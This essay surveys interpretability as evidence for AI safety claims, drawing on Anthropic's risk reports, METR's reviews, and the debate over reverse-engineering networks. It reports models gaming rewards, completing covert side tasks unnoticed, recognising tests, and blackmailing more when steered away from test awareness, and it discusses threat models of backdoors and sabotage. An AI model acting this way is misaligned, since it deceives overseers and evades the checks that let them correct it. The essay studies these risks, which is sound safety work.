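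There is some reason to hope that interpretability and behavioural tests make different mistakes. In Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests, the probe was useful partly because its mistakes differed from those of the language model it worked with. But those requests came from people, who mostly couldn't see how the probe worked. With a misaligned model, one cause could defeat both checks. For example, a goal that becomes active only in rare situations might leave no trace in the behaviour or activations that auditors look at. Researchers could use model organisms to measure how often both methods miss the same problem, and a developer would learn more from this than from the detection rate of either method alone.

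### How Anthropic uses white-box findings in its risk reports

Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for its own research and programming, so the April risk update mainly covers what the model could do inside the company, such as planting a backdoor in code to help a future model, corrupting a successor's training data, or quietly doing bad work on safety research. Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would attempt such things and whether the company's monitoring and security would stop them. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

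| Evidence about the model | What Anthropic found | Uses the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use by Anthropic's own staff | Reckless actions to finish difficult tasks, mostly by earlier versions, but no sign of dangerous hidden goals | No |
| Monitoring of training | The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the reward hacks (ways of gaming the training signal) used to test it | No |
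| Tests of covert ability | When reasoning at length, the model completed a secret side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models | No |
| Experience with earlier models | No warning signs of coherent hidden goals after release, with further reassurance from a "limited" amount of white-box work | A little |
| Steering against evaluation awareness | Modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, but little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation | Yes |

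The safety argument depends mostly on the rows that don't use the model's internals. The reasoning is roughly that a dangerous model would have to hide its goals across a huge amount of real use, and that Mythos Preview isn't good enough at keeping secrets, or at reasoning without writing things down, to do this. Steering addresses a gap in this argument. Ordinary use by staff may not include the extreme or hostile situations in which a model would misbehave, so Anthropic creates such situations in tests, but the model may recognise that they aren't real.

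Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably detect misalignment of this kind. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits, where the model worked with real tools on isolated computers. The update's conclusion would probably have held without any of the white-box findings, though with somewhat less confidence about unusual situations.

White-box evidence could be more valuable than this small role suggests, because a technical error exposed the model's chain of thought to the software that assigns rewards in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model's reasoning, but it may have made the model better at keeping things out of its chain of thought. By contrast, Anthropic reports that it didn't train against any monitor that reads activations. It also treats its audits and deployment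 monitoring like a held-out test set. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test to develop a remedy, and then train on a third kind of data.

By August, Anthropic had organised its argument into eight claims covering Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it, for example on ethical grounds. Anthropic adds that full understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet, and that a misaligned computation "need not be observable".

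Anthropic defines the danger by what happens inside the model, but its argument that the danger is small relies mostly on the model's behaviour and capabilities. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. The evidence for that claim comes largely from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise and deliberately fail. Mowshowitz thinks the NLA findings provide some reassurance on this point. This is a reasonable use of white-box evidence, because covert capabilities are what behavioural tests are worst at checking.

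Mowshowitz is less persuaded by Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. The tests may work fairly well on a typical model, but a dangerously misaligned model would have the strongest reasons to behave differently during testing. This objection is right as a matter of probability, because the tests' value depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass, and passes by ordinary models provide little evidence about that.

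Anthropic examined eight routes to catastrophe, from sabotaging research to undermining decisions in major governments. Another objection, from Mowshowitz, is that dealing with these eight threats is good evidence about unlisted ones only if nobody designed the defences with the list in mind. Anthropic rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased, although its claims would have implied "very low".

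### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

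A year earlier, METR had also judged the risk low partly because of limited capabilities, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR worried that evaluations might not reveal "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might have recognised the tests.

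The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Mythos Preview's success rate on secret side tasks was only 3.8%, but it had risen from about zero. When researchers told the model to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed, it attempted just one and succeeded about 35% of the time. Anthropic thinks this may have been a coincidence, because the same prompt made the model less successful on another set of tasks. If later models become good at acting covertly, a developer will need evidence that they aren't inclined to do so. Interpretability would have to supply this kind of evidence, and the METR reviewers thought Anthropic's was inadequate.

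### What outsiders can check

A safety claim is more convincing if someone other than the developer can test it. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies withhold for the powerful models that cause the most concern. An outsider can send prompts to a commercial model, but can't train a probe on its activations or check whether a feature labelled "deception" really represents deception.

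The METR reviewers had little access of this kind. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise from earlier in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

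Access has since improved at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic argued that it can't publish all its safety information, because some could help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and report their conclusions.

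Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. They can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check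 the removed evidence, so they still have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

Even with the weights, outside auditors would have to train their own NLAs and SAEs or rely on the company's, including its labels and its estimates of how often the tools are wrong. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

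In 2025, Amodei didn't want governments to require companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also called for controls on chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead in AI as time to get interpretability working and still stay ahead.

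California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, follows the disclosure approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an interpretability test or give evaluators a right to the weights. Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, in a reply to critics that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full. The European Union's AI Act goes further on access. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Regulators could use this access to apply white-box methods, but the Act doesn't give them a method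 that can show a model is free of dangerous mechanisms.

Companies and lawmakers therefore have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz summarises, objects that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objects that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. A developer with an inconclusive scan can release its model if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. At present, no developer could produce a better scan.

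## The dispute over full reverse-engineering

A developer could make a much stronger safety claim if researchers could explain everything its model does, because no dangerous mechanism could then remain in an unexamined part of the network. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, says people hope this would let them predict how a model will act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both used to work mainly towards complete understanding. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had changed course, and Anthropic's team did the same on 3 December 2026.

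### What the two teams changed

After cutting back its work on SAEs, DeepMind's team stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It kept its tools, including SAEs for discovery, and now also takes on projects it would once have considered outside the field. For example, team members read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro to look for odd behaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they found some evaluation awareness and something like frustration, including the sentence "My trust in reality is fading". They also found that this reading was much more productive once they had a goal for it.

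According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team previously tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how the components interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, as in the Mythos 5 incidents. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training, but much of this no longer starts from components. Anthropic lists recent studies of emotion concepts in Claude and of an internal "workspace" for thoughts that don't appear in its output.

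The two teams give different reasons for changing course. DeepMind's team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and others'. Lindsey stresses what safety work needs now, because there are incidents to explain and chains of thought are getting less informative. A team could change course for Lindsey's reasons and still believe that complete reverse-engineering is possible, so Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that the goal is out of reach.

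### Does the work have to pay off within ten years?

DeepMind's argument has four premises:

- Interpretability research should pay off within about ten years.
- Complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.
- Partial understanding is enough to do useful things.
- One more researcher is likely to achieve more on a safety task with a modern model than by joining the attempt to understand everything.

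Despite this, the team calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and doesn't think it is useless or should stop.

The ten-year premise rests partly on the team's belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive within two to five years, which makes work that produces useful results by then especially valuable. The team also thinks researchers make faster progress when they can check their results along the way, so it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

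The deadline is less of a problem for advocates of full reverse-engineering than it looks. If AI agents take over much of interpretability research, they might do in two years what would take people thirty. But the same agents would also speed up practical work, and the models to be explained will have become more complicated, so it's hard to say which side gains.

Researchers pursuing full reverse-engineering can also get feedback from measurable tests, such as the size of the largest network that anyone can fully explain. DeepMind's team wants a stricter test, which would judge reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach. This seems fair to funders who want results, but it could undervalue work that only becomes useful near the end. Explaining half of a network's mechanisms might not help with any task, even if it is progress toward a full explanation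 that would.

### The case for curiosity and the case for completeness

A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejected its whole style of reasoning, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that worrying about impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from them. The provocative version of the claim is that nobody could have worked out beforehand how the most important breakthroughs would matter. Newton would have had to predict how mechanics would change the world, and Darwin how the theory of evolution would. David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, also argued for curiosity-driven research in *In Defense of Curiosity*.

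Newton and Darwin are a biased sample of curious researchers, since people remember the ones who succeeded. Someone who expects extremely capable AI within five years could also accept the historical argument but reply that there isn't enough time for curiosity-driven research to pay off again.

The first case study in Neel Nanda's talk on DeepMind's new strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is better evidence for curiosity. In it, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. The project began with a question rather than a task. The researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail, so a team that only wanted to stop those mentions could have stopped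 too early. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not particularly helpful before that.

This supports loosely exploring a new model for a few weeks or months, but not trying to understand everything about it, since the researchers on that project understood very little of Sonnet 4.5 and never tried to explain the rest.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for completeness in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares today's practical methods to debugging a program by adding print statements. The programmer has to guess where the fault is, print a few values there, and guess again. With a real debugger, they can stop the program anywhere and see what it is doing. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may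 or may not be scheming. The Mythos 5 incidents fit this description, since no one established what the model privately believed.

Gao also argues that the ambitious programme is making progress. In late 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each part connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers traced this to a neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes single from double, and an attention head that copies the result to the position where the model predicts the closing mark.

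The drawback is that such models need far more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier. Gao's approach could still teach researchers what circuits look like in general. But a company that wants to know whether its current product is safe can use those findings only if the same circuits appear in the product.

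### Four obstacles

DeepMind's team gives several technical reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is far off.

**Superposition** is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts come out at half strength. The scheme works well if the concepts seldom occur together, but neither neuron can be interpreted by itself, so researchers first have to recover the three directions. This gets harder if a concept is spread over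 several layers, the case that DeepMind's team singles out.

**Approximation error** is what an SAE leaves out when it is used to recover those directions. Researchers can gauge its size by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several SAEs.

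Papers can easily make such a loss look small, because language models improve slowly as compute grows. A typical scaling curve has the form

L(C) = E + k · C^(−0.15)

Here L is the prediction loss, C is the training compute, k is a constant, and E is the part of the loss that compute cannot remove. Suppose E is 1.7, a model's loss is 2.0, and inserting an SAE raises it to 2.2. The total loss rises by only 10%, but the part that training can affect grows from 0.3 to 0.5. A model trained with (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15) ≈ 30 times less compute would have the same loss. Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the point seemed true, though the right curve is hard to find for a given model, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. By December 2025, DeepMind's team still saw no sign of the error going away.

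**Self-repair** distorts the experiments that researchers use to test an explanation. When they switch off one component, later ones may partly compensate. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, but later components add an extra 2 points when researchers switch it off. The score then drops by only 1, so the researchers underestimate the component's normal role by two thirds.

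Sampling matters because a model now writes thousands of tokens, calls tools and reads the results before it acts. Even a perfect account of how it produces one token would leave most of a run like Mythos 5's unexplained.

### A test with 432 parameters

If complete understanding is possible, researchers should be able to reach it first in very small networks. To test this, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released AlgZoo in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

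One of them reads ten numbers and says which position held the second largest. It keeps 16 activations, h, and updates them after each number x:

h_new = max(0, W·h_old + w·x)

After the last number, a final set of weights V turns h into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network has 16 weights in w, 16 · 16 = 256 in W and 10 · 16 = 160 in V, for a total of 432, few enough to fit on one printed page.

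By ARC's demanding standard, a good explanation of such a network should let someone estimate its accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is 95%, running the network on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.95 · 0.05/10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points. If an explanation doesn't meet the standard, ARC thinks it has missed something about why the network succeeds.

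When ARC released the collection, it believed it more or less fully understood a 32-parameter network that does the same task for three numbers. It had also put substantial effort into understanding the 432-parameter network, but had failed. Qwen3-32B, an open language model of moderate size, has about 74 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter one.

This is evidence against getting a full account of a frontier model soon, but it isn't decisive. Few people had tried to reverse-engineer these networks, and researchers had worked on them for much less time than on language models. An auditor also doesn't need to predict accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point, and could rule out a hidden search for the smallest number without meeting ARC's standard. DeepMind's team considers toy models too artificial to be a good default choice for research, because findings about them may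 not carry over to real models.

### Perhaps the neurons were legible all along

The biggest challenge to DeepMind's pessimism came in October 2026, with Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce while at OpenAI, and then spent years trying to untangle networks that weren't tangled.

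The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it to show that the network uses one neuron for unrelated things when it runs out of neurons. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

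Cammarata also retrained the network with ordinary design improvements that researchers had introduced for other reasons. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same training data and network size. Smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general, where larger versions had several for different kinds of car, but the smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should have been harder to interpret.

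For language models, earlier results had been dismal. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B treat the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles", and give these estimates:

| What the pole seems to do | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related ones | About 90% |
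| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

Many neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions apparently started with one and expanded from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Other work published in November supports parts of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that neurons are sparse and that people can describe them concisely in ways that predict when they will be active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a research programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron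 in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the Gospel of John, and it added "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Shone and Dunlap's results also bear on self-repair. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which fits DeepMind's complaint that switching off one part proves little. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it.

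### What legible neurons would and wouldn't settle

The percentages should be treated with caution because they depend on what counts as "one thing", as Cammarata admits. Almost any two things have something in common, so a determined reader could find a theme for many neurons that don't have one. Predictions are therefore better evidence than labels, and the companion paper's tests are stronger evidence than the essay's examples. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some of the closer checks used fairly small samples.

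Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and said OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the findings, though not a reason to reject them.

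These loss increases must also be converted into training compute, as with SAE errors. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports from the companion paper that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one kind of model's loss by 2.9%. In the example above, that would raise the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, and the part that training can affect from 0.3 to 0.358, which corresponds to about three times less training compute. This is much better than a factor of 30, but the discarded activations would still have held a fair amount of what the model learned. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the results apply to closed models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

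According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Hilton, from the AlgZoo team, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Hilton and Cammarata are mostly measuring different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can describe, while Hilton wants to know how the network gets its results. In the AlgZoo network, someone could describe each of the 16 activations in a sentence and still not know why the combination finds the second-largest number 95% of the time rather than 80%. Errors also accumulate along a chain of neurons. If 97% of neurons are legible and a decision depends on 30 of them, the chance that all 30 are legible is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, assuming the illegible ones are scattered at random. Even if all 30 are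 legible, each description is only approximately right.

Cammarata's results, if they hold up, remove one of DeepMind's four obstacles and weaken the case for using SAEs. Researchers could study the network directly, without the approximation error that an SAE introduces. But long runs that involve sampling and tool use would be as hard to explain as before.

### Training an AI to do the explaining

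Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, also responded to the December 2025 debate, proposing a third route in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Steinhardt agrees with DeepMind's team that research should be tied to real behaviour, and with Gao that networks build complicated computations out of simpler parts, which good explanations will have to use. But Steinhardt thinks reverse-engineering by hand is indirect and perhaps impossible, and instead proposes training AI assistants to explain other models' internals. The assistants would be scored on something measurable, such as whether their explanations predict what the model will do. More data and compute should then give better explanations, as they do elsewhere in machine learning.

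The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are similar, but they are trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict behaviour. They gave no benefit in Karvonen and colleagues' test of prompt edits. Scoring an assistant on how well it predicts the effects of such edits might help, but a developer would still have to trust one network's account of another, and a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Complete reverse-engineering is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

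### Where should the next researcher go?

DeepMind's advice is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on, so it depends on what everyone else is doing. In December 2025, many people were working on SAEs and circuits and few on reasoning models, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends reasoning models partly because they were neglected. A year later, two of the best-known teams have moved towards practical work. If others follow, full reverse-engineering will become the neglected area, and the same reasoning could favour it. OpenAI, Goodfire and ARC still do some of this work.

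A stronger part of the argument is that today's models will soon be obsolete. DeepMind's team thinks most facts about these models aren't directly useful for safety, and that research on them mainly shows which methods work. A complete account of Qwen3-32B would therefore be valuable chiefly as proof that complete accounts are possible. If it took ten years of work by hand, it would show very little about the models in use by then, but if agents could repeat the work on each new model in a week, it would change what developers can claim about safety. Researchers who pursue full reverse-engineering could strengthen their case a lot by reporting how the effort grows with network size.

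### How much understanding is enough?

The remaining premise, that partial understanding is enough, has the most evidence but is also the vaguest. Probes block dangerous requests even though nobody knows in detail how the models represent danger. But because Anthropic's researchers didn't know everything that their steering vectors changed in Sonnet 4.5, they couldn't say how often the model would really misbehave.

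An older debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, tried to put a number on "enough". One way to score an explanation is to replace part of a model, or all of it, with what the explanation says it does, and measure how much of the performance survives:

share explained = (loss of a crude baseline − loss with the explanation) / (loss of a crude baseline − loss of the real model)

Simple skills account for most of the score. Suppose a baseline that predicts words only from their frequency has a loss of 7, an old small model has 3.3, and a modern one has 2. An explanation that covered only what the small model can do would score (7 − 3.3)/(7 − 2) = 74%, yet explain none of the abilities that make the modern model dangerous. One side estimated that an explanation scoring below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, and concluded that a useful explanation must score about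 99%.

Existing explanations fell far short of that. Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, are among the field's most celebrated discoveries, but the participants guessed that replacing them with code that does pure induction would recover only 10% to 20% of their contribution. Another of the best-studied components is a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating words. Researchers could explain 77% of it with a loose description and 30% to 40% with a more specific one.

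The other side doubted that anything like 99% was necessary. Models might be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, in which case no tidy explanation would score 99%. Most of a better model's advantage may also come from a few crucial places where it gets something right, and researchers could study those and ignore the rest. But even this side thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature would require something like 99.9%.

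Both positions could be right for different purposes, since monitoring for one behaviour probably requires much less understanding than ruling out hidden goals. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in a small network that they understand unusually well, giving auditors explanations that cover 50%, 90% or 99% of it, and recording how often the auditors find the flaws. Nobody has yet shown how much of a network people need to understand to achieve any of the safety goals.
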